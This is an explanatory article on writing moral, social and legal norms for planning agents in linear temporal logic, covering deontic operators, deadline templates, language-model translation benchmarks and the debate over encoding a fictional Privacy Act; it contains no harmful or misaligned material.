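# Planning under moral and social norms written in temporal logic

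## Norms, plans and temporal logic

Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that turns the present state into one that satisfies a goal. In planning under norms, the agent should also follow rules about what it must, must not and may do on the way to the goal. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how facts hold and change over time. Researchers in multi-agent systems, planning and robotics use it to write such rules precisely enough for a computer to check them.

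Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, describes the states within which an agent should remain. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, points out that this is a small part of deciding what to do, which also involves making plans, choosing among them, committing to one and carrying it out. In one of his examples of planning, a traveller who has to get to the airport knows which actions are available, what each one requires and what it brings about, and looks for a sequence that ends at the airport. This description includes no norms, so it does not rule out a plan that involves driving on the pavement.

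### What makes a rule a norm

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, and the agent can break it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on training agents to follow norms, gives examples of legal norms (traffic law), social norms (queueing) and ethical norms (fairness in automated decisions).

A norm differs from a physical constraint in that an agent can break it. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated cleaning robot that shows the difference. Once the robot's battery is empty, its only available action is beDead, which does nothing. The robot cannot vacuum in that state because the model doesn't include the action, not because a norm forbids it. The model does let the robot talk to someone who is in the middle of a phone call. Doing so violates a norm, but the simulation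 continues as before.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that violating an obligation produces an illegal situation, whereas violating any other kind of constraint produces an inconsistent one. The usual logic of necessity holds that whatever is necessary is true. The matching principle for duty, that whatever is obligatory is true, fails because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) puts it, "obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen."

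A designer can always turn a norm into a hard constraint by removing the forbidden actions from the agent's repertoire. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) compares this with a softer system in which every joint action has a cost for each agent. Agents can still take destructive actions in that system, but the cost discourages them from doing so.

A robot that misses a goal has not necessarily done anything wrong, and its owner can drop the goal at will. Neither is true of a norm, yet goals and norms may look identical when written as formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) uses temporal logic to give learning agents tasks, such as eventually reaching region A and, after any visit to region B, reaching region C while avoiding D. The same notation could express a delivery robot's legal duties, so whoever builds the agent has to record separately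 which formulas are norms.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logicians write O p for "p is obligatory" and usually define the other notions from it. A prohibition of p is an obligation of its opposite, O ¬p, where ¬ means "not". A permission is the absence of a prohibition:

P p ≡ ¬O ¬p

Obligation and permission are then duals, meaning that each can be defined from the other with two negations. If you have to return a friend's car by noon, it is impermissible not to return it by then. Buying the friend dinner as well is optional, since neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory. In the traditional scheme, everything is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. This division assumes O p → ¬O ¬p, which rules out conflicting obligations, though incompatible promises seem to create them.

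Permission causes trouble of its own. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a driver who strays up to a building site with the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". The site's staff may enter, and their permission is more than an absence of prohibition, because a prohibition exists and the sign carves an exception out of it. Hence two notions:

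- A *weak permission* holds when the rules contain no prohibition of the act.
- A *strong permission* holds when the rules explicitly permit the act, typically as an exception to a prohibition.

The duality captures only weak permission. The Australian consumer credit law that Governatori and colleagues discuss forbids engaging in credit activities, with a civil penalty of 2,000 units, but exempts licence holders. If the prohibition were deleted, everyone would have a weak permission. A licence holder's strong permission would still matter, because it could keep a future prohibition from applying to them. Nobody can violate a permission, so a licence holder who never lends breaks no rule, and writing the exception as a duty ("licence holders must lend") would get the law wrong.

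### Traces and temporal operators

Judging an agent's behaviour over time requires a *trace*, the sequence of world states that the behaviour produces. Each state is a set of atomic propositions, the basic facts true at that moment. For example, {clean, docked} means that the room is clean and the robot is docked, and { } means that neither is true.

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single trace. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, it has become the most widely used temporal logic in computer science, where traces represent runs of a computer system. Its use for norms is more contentious. Governatori doubts that LTL suits real-life norms, but Alechina and Dastani (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that his argument rules out only one poor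 translation of norms into LTL.

Formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and a few temporal operators. Write σ for an infinite trace and σᵢ for what remains of it from position i onward, counting from zero. An atomic proposition is true on σ if it belongs to the first state. Two operators then suffice to define the rest:

- X φ ("next") is true on σ if φ is true on σ₁.
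- φ U ψ ("until") is true on σ if there is some k ≥ 0 such that ψ is true on σₖ and φ is true on σⱼ for every j from 0 up to, but not including, k.

"Eventually" is defined as F φ ≡ true U φ. "Always" is defined as G φ ≡ ¬F ¬φ, so φ always holds if its negation never does. "Weak until" is defined as φ W ψ ≡ (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, which, unlike U, does not require ψ to ever hold.

The traces below show each operator holding and failing. LTL traces are infinite, so the last state shown repeats forever. "Quiet" means the robot is silent, and "over" means a phone call has ended.

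| Formula | Holds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| X clean | { }, {clean}, { } | {clean}, { }, {clean} |
| G clean | {clean}, {clean}, {clean} | {clean}, { }, {clean} |
| F docked | { }, { }, {docked} | { }, { }, { } |
| quiet U over | {quiet}, {quiet}, {over} | {quiet}, {quiet}, {quiet} |
| quiet W over | {quiet}, {quiet}, {quiet} | {quiet}, { }, {over} |

G clean is false if clean is false at even one moment, whatever happens later. No finite part of an infinite trace can show that F docked is false, because the robot may still return to its dock. The future here includes the present, which is the convention in computer science but often not in philosophy. A robot that is already docked therefore satisfies F docked, and if the call is over at the start, quiet U over holds even if the robot is not quiet.

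Some planners work with finite traces, and there a formula has to come true before the last state or not at all.

Temporal operators can be nested. The encyclopedia's example is a messaging system that must never mark a message as sent before an acknowledgment comes back, and must always get one eventually: G(Sent → (¬MarkedSent U AckReturned)). The outer G applies the inner requirement each time a message goes out.

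Branching-time logics such as CTL and CTL* evaluate formulas on a tree of possible futures. They add quantifiers over the tree's branches, which can express "on every path, always p" or "on some path, eventually p". LTL has no such quantifiers, so checking whether all of an agent's possible behaviours comply with a norm means testing the same formula on every trace.

### Automata, decision processes and policies

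Nobody can inspect every state of an infinite trace. The standard tool is an *automaton*, a finite machine that reads a trace one state at a time and tracks the formula's status. For quiet U over, three positions are enough: waiting, satisfied and violated. The machine starts in waiting and remains there while the call lasts and the robot is quiet. When it reads a state in which the call is over, it moves to satisfied. If the robot speaks during the call, the machine moves to violated. Once it reaches satisfied or violated, it stays there.

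Weak until uses the same machine as until, and the two formulas differ only on a run that stays in waiting forever. Handling such runs requires an acceptance condition for infinite runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz use Rabin automata, whose condition is a list of pairs (Fin, Inf) of sets of positions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits each position in Fin only finitely often and some position in Inf infinitely often. The formula quiet W over needs only one pair, with Fin = {violated} and Inf = {waiting, satisfied}. For quiet U over, Fin is the same and Inf is {satisfied}. Known algorithms convert any LTL formula into a Rabin automaton.

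The automaton represents the rule, and the world is usually modeled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action taken there leads to each possible next state. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, one action in state S₁ leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.95 and moves it to S₂ with probability 0.05. Many MDPs also include a reward for each transition, but Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out.

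A *labelled* MDP also specifies which facts hold in each state, and these labels connect the model to the logic. The thesis labels one state "dog", another "dog" and "cold", and gives a third no labels. An agent that passes through them in that order produces the trace {dog}, {dog, cold}, { }, which an automaton can read.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action. The simplest kind depends only on the current state, which is often not enough to follow a norm. Suppose the robot must warn the person before it starts vacuuming. If the state records only where everyone is standing, the robot beside the mess cannot tell whether it has already given the warning. Its policy has to depend on the history, and the automaton's position summarizes the part of the history that matters. Because actions have uncertain results, one policy can produce many traces, so a planner has to consider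 the probability that the trace will satisfy the formula.

### The cleaning robot and its four norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot cleans the floors of one or more rooms while a simulated person wanders between them and makes messes. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery. Waiting restores three units of battery at the dock and uses one unit anywhere else. The robot also has "health" that it cannot replenish. Some messes damage the robot if it vacuums them, and some injure a person who walks into the room. If the robot is in the same room as the person, it can warn the person about a mess, and the person can then enter safely. Its remaining actions are docking, undocking and moving in four directions.

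The robot has four norms:

| Norm | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| N1, a duty | Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean |
| N2, a safety norm | Do not be damaged | G ¬robotDamaged |
| N3, a moral norm | Do not injure humans or let them be injured | for every x: G(human(x) → ¬injured(x)) |
| N4, a social norm | Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | for every h: G(human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h))) |

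Here r is the robot. LTL as defined above has no variables, but when the set of people is fixed, "for every x" is shorthand for one copy of the formula per person.

The paper prints N3 without the outer brackets, so on the usual reading G would apply to human(x) alone. The formula would then mean that anyone who is human at every moment is uninjured at the first moment, which would not rule out later injuries. With the brackets, the implication has to hold at every moment, as the English wording requires.

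Because N4 uses the strong until (U), it requires both that the robot never talks while the person is talking and that the person eventually stops each time they start. The robot controls only the first condition, so even a silent robot would violate N4 if the person never stopped talking. Replacing U with the weak until (W) removes the second condition.

None of the four formulas contains an operator for obligation. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat every norm on the list as obligatory and give each one a weight to settle conflicts. This keeps the logic simple but leaves no direct way to add a strong permission to the list, such as permission to interrupt a phone call when there is broken glass next door.

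Someone first has to state the norms for a robot like this as formulas, along with their exceptions and what the robot must do after a violation. A planner can then check a proposed plan against the norms and, if no plan complies with all of them, choose among the imperfect ones. The robot then has to act, perhaps in a house for which it has no reliable model. Since the household's rules will change while the robot is running, it also has to adapt as people add, override or withdraw norms.

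## Writing a rule as a temporal formula

To write "return the book by the due date" in LTL, an author must decide what triggers the duty, what fulfils it, and at which step a failure becomes a violation. A few templates cover most cases. In the table, c is the trigger, p is the act or fact the norm concerns, and d is the deadline.

| Kind of norm | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | G ¬p | Never injure a person |
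| Conditional prohibition | G(c → ¬p) | Do not vacuum while someone is asleep |
| Punctual duty | G(c → p) or G(c → X p) | Have the hotel door unlocked when a guest is at it |
| Maintenance obligation until a deadline | G(c → (p W d)) | Keep an account in credit for 30 days after opening it |
| Achievement obligation by a deadline | G(c → (¬d U p)) | Return a library book by its due date |

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) defines a punctual duty as one that the agent must fulfil at once when the trigger occurs. If the agent can react only after observing the trigger, "at once" has to mean the next step, and the duty should be written as X p. The X operator also suits rules about consecutive actions. *Robofriend* (2023), a report on a storytelling robotic teddy bear, uses G(ask_question → X ¬ask_question) to stop the robot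 from asking two questions in a row.

In the maintenance template, p has to hold from the trigger up to the step before d. The duty no longer applies at d, so for the bank account d should be the first step after the 30 days. The template uses weak until so that the duty continues if d never occurs.

### A library loan

The achievement template looks odd because its "until" applies to the deadline: the due date must not arrive until the book is back. Suppose a reader borrows a book at step 1 and it is due at step 4. Counting from step 0, these are the traces for a return at step 3 and a return at step 5:

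- { }, {borrow}, { }, {return}, {due}, { }
- { }, {borrow}, { }, { }, {due}, {return}

The norm is G(borrow → (¬due U return)). Only step 1 contains "borrow", so ¬due U return has to hold only there. It requires "return" to be true at some step k ≥ 1 and "due" to be false at every step from 1 to k − 1. If the reader returns the book at step 3, the formula is true, because "due" is false at steps 1 and 2. If the reader returns it at step 5, the formula is false, because "due" is already true at step 4, and no later return can make it true.

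A return at step 4 would comply, because the definition of until places no condition on "due" at step k itself. A library that requires books to be returned strictly before the due step needs the rule ¬due U (return ∧ ¬due).

### What a deadline settles

Without a deadline, the norm would be G(borrow → F return), and a borrower could keep the book for decades without violating it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, make the same point with the example of a seller who owes a customer a receipt and can always promise to provide it later.

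The template does not specify whether a duty continues after its deadline. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, compare an unpaid invoice, which the customer still has to pay after the 30 days are up, with a wedding cake, which is useless after the wedding. Both duties fit G(c → (¬d U p)). For the invoice, whoever writes the norms can add a separate one, G(invoice → F pay). A customer who pays on day 35 then violates the deadline norm but complies with the added one. For the cake, the extra norm is left out.

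Deadlines such as "within ten minutes" are awkward to write in LTL, which has steps but no clock. "p within two steps" is written p ∨ X(p ∨ X p), and each further step adds another X. If a step lasts one second, a ten-minute deadline needs 600 nested X operators. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk instead attach a real time to each state and write a norm as a triple of a trigger, a condition to achieve and the time allowed.

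They also noticed that repeated triggers can make it unclear which deadline counts. If a fire alarm means that everyone must leave within ten minutes, the deadline should not keep moving while the alarm rings. But if someone announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has ten minutes to leave, and repeats the announcement two minutes later, people arguably have until minute 12. An LTL norm of the form "always, if the trigger occurs, leave within ten minutes" creates a separate requirement at every trigger, so the earliest deadline binds. This is right for the alarm, but in the announcement case it wrongly treats leaving at minute 11 as a violation. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk let the designer specify whether applying a norm blocks later applications or cancels earlier ones.

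### Strong until where weak until belongs

The strong until in the cleaning robot's norm N4 makes compliance depend on the person falling silent. For a single person, the formula splits into two requirements:

G(¬talk U ¬talking) ≡ G(talking → ¬talk) ∧ G F ¬talking

Weak until drops the second requirement, G F ¬talking, and leaves only the first, which is the conditional prohibition in the table, so N4 can be written without an until.

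Strong until is appropriate when the agent must bring about the event on the operator's right-hand side, as the reader must return the book. If that event only ends the duty and need not happen, the formula should use weak until. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), which turns English constraints on a robot into LTL, translates "don't go to B until you go to A" with weak until, so a robot that stays away from both places complies.

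### When an obligation exists

The LTL templates separate compliant traces from violating ones, but they do not indicate whether an agent is under an obligation at a given moment. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, builds on an earlier analysis of deadlines in the branching-time logic CTL, where the obligation is itself a formula that is true in some states and false in others. The analysis uses a special proposition, Viol, which marks states where a violation occurs. An agent is obliged to achieve p by d if, on every possible future, reaching d without having achieved p leads to a violation:

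O(p ≤ d) ≡ ¬E(¬p U (¬p ∧ d ∧ ¬Viol))

E means "on some path". The formula rules out any future in which p stays false up to and including the deadline and no violation occurs at that moment.

This definition handles combined duties sensibly, since someone who has to visit the bank by Friday and the dentist by Friday does not have to be in both places at once. Strangely, though, the obligation exists automatically if p is already true, because no future that the formula excludes can then begin. A reader who hands in a book today is then "obliged" to hand it in by any date, even if no rule ever required it. This happens because the definition describes the obligation only through its violation, and adding conditions for success might remove the problem. Broersen extends the analysis to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what agents can bring about through their strategies.

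### Two loans and one return

Propositional LTL has no way to tell one instance of a norm from another. Suppose the reader borrows one book at step 1 and another at step 2, returns only one of them at step 3, and both are due at step 4:

{ }, {borrow}, {borrow}, {return}, {due}

The norm applies at steps 1 and 2. Both times, the return at step 3 comes before the due step, so the formula is true although one book is still missing. The formula can also wrongly count a second loan as overdue if a reader returns the first book early and then borrows another, because the first book's due date may arrive while the second is out.

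For a library with a fixed stock, the author can write one copy of the norm per book, with propositions such as borrow_A, due_A and return_A. This does not work for instances that nobody can list in advance, such as a customer's future invoices.

In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) solve the problem by storing times. Their logic, an extension of the branching-time logic CTL*, has an operator that saves the current time in a variable for later use in the formula. Each violation is then labelled with the norm, the agent, the time from which the duty applied and the time at which the violation occurred. A tenant who misses the rent in May and again in June commits two violations with different times, and each can trigger its own repair or fine.

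In this logic, a deadline brings a new violation if the number of deadlines so far exceeds the number of times the agent has done what was required plus the number of earlier violations. For example, if a tenant has paid only once by the second deadline and has no earlier violation, the second deadline brings one. A tenant who paid twice before the first deadline commits no violation at either deadline.

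The logic can represent only one outstanding obligation per norm at a time. As Mellema and Dignum point out, a tenant does not owe June's rent until May's deadline has passed or May's rent is paid. The logic therefore cannot represent two library loans with different due dates as simultaneous obligations under one norm. Mellema and Dignum leave open whether an algorithm can always decide if a formula of the logic is valid. Soldà and colleagues avoid clocks and use a template called a repeater, which carries an obligation forward from one step to the next.

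### Translating from English

People make many mistakes when they write LTL. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on an applied logic course and researchers who had already worked with LTL. When translating short English sentences into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, where the students got 23–24% wrong and the researchers 15%.

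The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. Without its outer G, the library norm becomes borrow → (¬due U return), which applies only to a book borrowed at step 0. A reader who borrows at step 1 could keep the book forever without violating it. Others added an operator, as in G(red) U ¬red, which requires a light to be red forever before it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but a trace on which the light is off at the start satisfies it, because "until" allows its second condition to hold immediately.

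Language models can write a first draft of a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements taken from software specification documents. Each model made five attempts at each requirement, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, though someone still has to identify the correct one. The most frequent errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a proposition badly (29). Another 23 formulas could be true even when the requirement was violated.

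The models did worst on rules about who may do what. Only 17% of attempts were right for a requirement that allows manual override except under two conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here a means that an automatic mode is active, e and h are the excluded conditions, and p means that the system permits override. When e is true, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true whatever the value of p, and the formula never rules out an override. It also needs a prohibition such as G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). On a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, 27% of attempts were right, and many formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners. Norms often contain such permissions and exclusions, so the average scores probably overstate how accurately norms would be translated.

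Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, with 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. They generated the formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase most of the results. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 68% right without examples in its prompt and 69% with them. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some nested temporal operators nine deep. The templates above go no deeper than two, so a typical norm should be easier to translate than the average item in this test.

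However, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 48% when the sentences referred to coloured regions that a robot could visit. The model had to match ordinary words to the propositions of a particular environment as well as get the logic right. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English and Walker (2025) had already found this weakness in earlier systems, which translated the logical structure accurately but had trouble connecting it to a given world. For N4, this kind of error would produce a well-formed formula in which "talking" refers to the wrong fact, perhaps that the television is on.

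Newer models may well score higher on all these tests, but Newcomb and Ochoa expect the kinds of error to remain informative longer than the model rankings.

Written rules are hard to formalize partly because they leave out facts that every reader knows. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) addresses this for traffic rules, although its output is in the logic programming language PROLOG, not LTL. A language model first identifies the duties, permissions and prohibitions, then describes the situation in plain language with the implicit facts filled in, and finally writes the logic. In one case, the model adds that the line marking prohibits crossing into the oncoming lane to overtake.

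### Inferring norms from behaviour

Many social norms have no written version to translate. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) introduced the problem of inferring LTL formulas from an agent's behaviour in a Markov decision process. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, summarizes the method. It searches for formulas that are simple and that also make this difference as low as possible:

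Viol(observed behaviour) − Viol(random behaviour)

Viol is the expected violation of the formula, based on how many time steps one would have to delete from a trace to make the formula true. Subtracting the value for random behaviour keeps out trivial answers. A formula that is true of every trace has a Viol of zero for both observed and random behaviour, so it scores zero. A norm that people keep and a random agent often breaks scores well below zero. The search returns a set of candidates that trade simplicity against fit, and someone has to choose one. A related method learns how much weight people give to each norm.

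Kasenberg reports that the method found norms that explained the observed behaviour in several simple domains. But a rule can fit behaviour well without being a norm. Suppose every reader returns books a day early out of caution. The rule "return by the day before the due date" is as simple as the real rule and fits their behaviour equally well, but a random agent would break it more often. The method would tend to select it over the real rule, even though returning books early is only a habit.

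### Testing a formula before using it

Software can check that a formula is well formed, that some trace satisfies it and that it is not trivially true. Passing these checks is weak evidence that the formula means what its author intended. In tests of the translation system *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86% of the outputs passed all three checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the intended formula. At least 58% of the outputs therefore passed the checks but were wrong.

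Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it before the robot acts. This should expose a missing G, because the English will lack the word "always". It is less likely to expose the mistake in N4. Their rules translate strong until as "holds until", and an English speaker can easily accept "the robot is silent until the person stops talking" without noticing that the formula requires the person to stop. In Greenman and colleagues' study, half of one year's students confused strong and weak until when translating formulas into English.

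Example traces avoid the ambiguity of English. The author lists some traces that should comply and some that should not, preferably before seeing the formula, then checks whether the formula classifies them correctly. The benchmark by English and Walker includes sample traces for this purpose. For developers who are not experts in the logic, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. When two candidate formulas look right, the most useful trace is one that satisfies one formula and violates the other. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) bases a learning method on questions that distinguish between candidates.

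The best traces to try are the rule's edge cases. For N4, one is a trace in which a person never stops talking. For the library rule, the author should try a return exactly on the due step, a due date that never arrives, and two loans followed by a single return. The formula accepts the trace with two loans, so "borrow" and "return" have to identify the book.

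## Stating permissions and exceptions

LTL can express a prohibition as G ¬p, but it has no standard way to express a permission. Real rules contain many permissions, usually as exceptions to prohibitions, and researchers disagree about whether this makes LTL unsuitable for norms. Much of the argument concerns one short statute, which Governatori invented but based on Australian privacy law.

### A fictional Privacy Act

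The Act has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information, except under a court order that authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information, unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they don't overlap. Write A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori's reading of the Act gives these results:

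| Facts | Status |
|---|---|
| C | Compliant |
| No C, no A, no D | Compliant |
| No C, but A and B | Weakly compliant: the violation is compensated |
| No C, and A without B | Not compliant |
| No C, but D | Not compliant |

If more than one row applies, a single "not compliant" is enough to make the behaviour illegal.

The Act's difficulty comes from Section 3, whose exception depends on whether another action is permitted, which no one can observe. Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses collecting it, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed. He admits that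 this was not a proper validation, but his critics also accept the conclusion.

### Governatori's translation

Obligation and permission are duals in deontic logic, as G and F are in LTL. A prohibition has to hold at every moment, so Governatori writes "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. By duality, "A is permitted" then becomes F A.

He cannot simply list the Act's rules in this form, because when there is a court order, the prohibition would give G ¬A and the exception would give F A, which contradict each other. He therefore moves the exception into the prohibition's condition, so that the prohibition applies only if there is no court order.

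Section 2 creates a compensatory obligation, one whose fulfilment makes up for a violation. An obvious attempt is (G ¬A ∧ A) → G B, "if A is forbidden and happens anyway, B is required". The condition can never be true, because G ¬A already means that A does not happen. Governatori instead defines a new operator, ⊗, which is equivalent to this LTL formula:

φ ⊗ ψ ≡ G φ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ F ψ)

Either φ always holds, or it fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later. The whole Act then becomes four formulas. The labels are Governatori's and are unrelated to the cleaning robot's norms.

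| Label | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for it |
| N2 | C → F A | With a court order, A is permitted |
| N3 | G ¬A → G ¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D |
| N4 | F A → F D | If A is permitted, so is D |

Behaviour complies if all four formulas are true at every step. If they had to be true only at the start, one destruction would compensate for any number of illegal collections.

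The company's behaviour gives this trace:

{ }, {A, D}, {B}, { }

At step 1, N1 is true because B follows A. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes N3's condition, G ¬A, false. N4 is true because A and D both happen. The formulas are also true at every other step, so the translation classifies the company as compliant, although the lawyers consider it guilty.

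### The reply

Alechina and Dastani, replying with Brian Logan, blame the translation. F A means that A will happen, not that A is permitted. N2 therefore requires anyone with a court order to use it, and N4 requires anyone who will collect personal information to also collect medical information. N3 expresses "A is forbidden" as "A never happens", so once the company breaks the prohibition on A, the condition of N3 is false and the prohibition on D no longer applies.

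The four formulas also misclassify much more ordinary behaviour. N3 is equivalent to F D → F A, so N3 and N4 together require that either both A and D occur or neither does. A company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it and collects no medical information violates N4, although it is weakly compliant under the Act. It could satisfy the formulas by collecting medical information too. Governatori noticed that the formulas link A and D in this way, but called it harmless for his purpose.

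N1 has a fault that the reply does not mention. It checks for a court order only at the step where the formula is evaluated, but ⊗ covers all later steps. If a company has no order at step 0, gets one at step 1 and then collects personal information, N1 requires it to destroy what it lawfully collected. Governatori had rejected a simpler template for this reason.

Alechina and Dastani drop the attempt to translate "forbidden" and "permitted" and describe the traces instead:

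- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

A trace is fully compliant if every step has either a court order or no collection. It is weakly compliant if at least one illegal collection of personal information occurs, B follows every such collection, and nobody collects medical information without an order. Alechina, Logan and Dastani describe weak compliance as a small violation that would deserve a small sanction in the journal version of the argument (*Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2018).

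Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. To see why, negate the formula for violating traces:

G(¬C → ¬D) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B)

Every trace that is not violating is either weakly or fully compliant. If it contains an illegal collection of personal information, it satisfies F(¬C ∧ A) and is weakly compliant. Otherwise, neither A nor D ever happens without a court order, so the trace is fully compliant. Conversely, both compliance formulas imply the negation of the violation formula, so no compliant trace is violating.

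Four short traces show how the two translations differ:

| Trace | Under the Act | Governatori's formulas | Alechina and Dastani's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| { }, {A, D}, {B}, { } | Not compliant | All true | Violating |
| { }, {A}, {B}, { } | Weakly compliant | N4 false | Weakly compliant |
| {C}, {C}, {C} | Compliant | N2 false | Fully compliant |
| { }, {C, A, D}, { } | Compliant | N1 false | Fully compliant |

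Governatori's formulas give the wrong answer every time.

The three replacement formulas only approximate the Act. F B sets no deadline, and it treats "destroyed unread" as a fact about one moment, although it depends on everything that has happened since the collection. Alechina and Dastani note both problems and suggest ¬read U destroyed for the second. Replacing F B with this formula throughout preserves the three-way division, because the proof doesn't depend on what F B means. But, as with the two library loans, one act of destruction could still count for several collections unless the propositions identify the data.

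### What remains in dispute

Governatori had already conceded much of this. He states in his paper that the example defeats one formalisation, and that some LTL encoding of the Act may exist. He also agrees that F is a poor way to express permission, but argues that without it LTL cannot express permissions at all, and that most real laws need them.

He objects to other encodings on the assumption that someone would list a system's compliant traces and write formulas to fit them. People would then have to work out for themselves which norms apply and which traces violate them. Checking the system against those formulas would be "totally uninformative", because they came from that system and it would always pass.

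Alechina and Dastani wrote their formulas from the Act, not from the behaviour of any system, so the charge that the formulas are uninformative does not hold. Anyone can test a new system against them, and it may fail, as Governatori's own example does.

But he is right that people have to do the normative reasoning first. Section 3 uses the word "permitted" where the formulas have C, so somebody had to notice that a court order is the only thing in this Act that permits collecting personal information. Suppose parliament adds that a person's consent, E, also permits it. In a logic with permissions, the author adds one rule, "if E, then A is permitted", and the permission to collect medical information follows. In the LTL version, the author has to replace C with C ∨ E in all six places where it appears, including the parts about medical information, which the amendment doesn't mention. If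 the author misses one, the formulas no longer match the amended Act.

So LTL can express which traces comply with the Act, but it does not derive this from the norms. The exchange did not settle the wider argument. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) made the same case against using LTL to check business processes, and Governatori repeated it in a talk after the reply. According to the review *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), LTL seems to be the most popular language for writing compliance rules, though the debate about its suitability continues.

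Switching to a logic with a permission operator does not necessarily solve the problem. Governatori shows that the paradox also appears in standard deontic logic, where something is permitted if it is true in at least one legally acceptable situation. A situation with a violation is acceptable if the violation is compensated, so the violation itself counts as permitted. He suspects that any logic that defines permission this way has a similar problem.

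### Deriving the formula from the norms

One answer to Governatori's objection is to do the normative reasoning in a different logic and use LTL only for the result. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni developed this method for learning agents in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They first distinguish two meanings of "expressing a norm in LTL". An *explicit* representation is an LTL formula that behaves like an obligation, while an *implicit* representation is a formula true of exactly the traces that comply with the norm.

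They prove that the explicit kind is impossible. Suppose an LTL formula O(p, q) meant "p is obligatory when q" and were true of a trace exactly when the trace complied. Then O(p, q) is true of any trace that complies with it. The negation, ¬O(p, q), should mean that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the same trace also complies with ¬O(p, q), and both formulas must be true of it, which is a contradiction.

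The proof assumes that truth and compliance match for permissions as well as obligations. An implicit representation doesn't need this assumption, because its negation describes the violating traces and is not meant to express a permission. The implicit representation of a single obligation to do p whenever q holds is G(q → p), one of the ordinary templates.

For a whole set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues use *defeasible deontic logic*, in which a rule applies unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The logic also has rules for what counts as what, so that "picking up wood counts as deforestation" can connect an action to a general prohibition. Their algorithm works as follows:

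1. List every possible combination of the atomic propositions.
2. For each combination, treat it as the facts and use a theorem prover to derive what is obligatory.
3. If something obligatory does not hold, mark the combination as a bad state.
4. Write an LTL formula that says the agent never enters a bad state.

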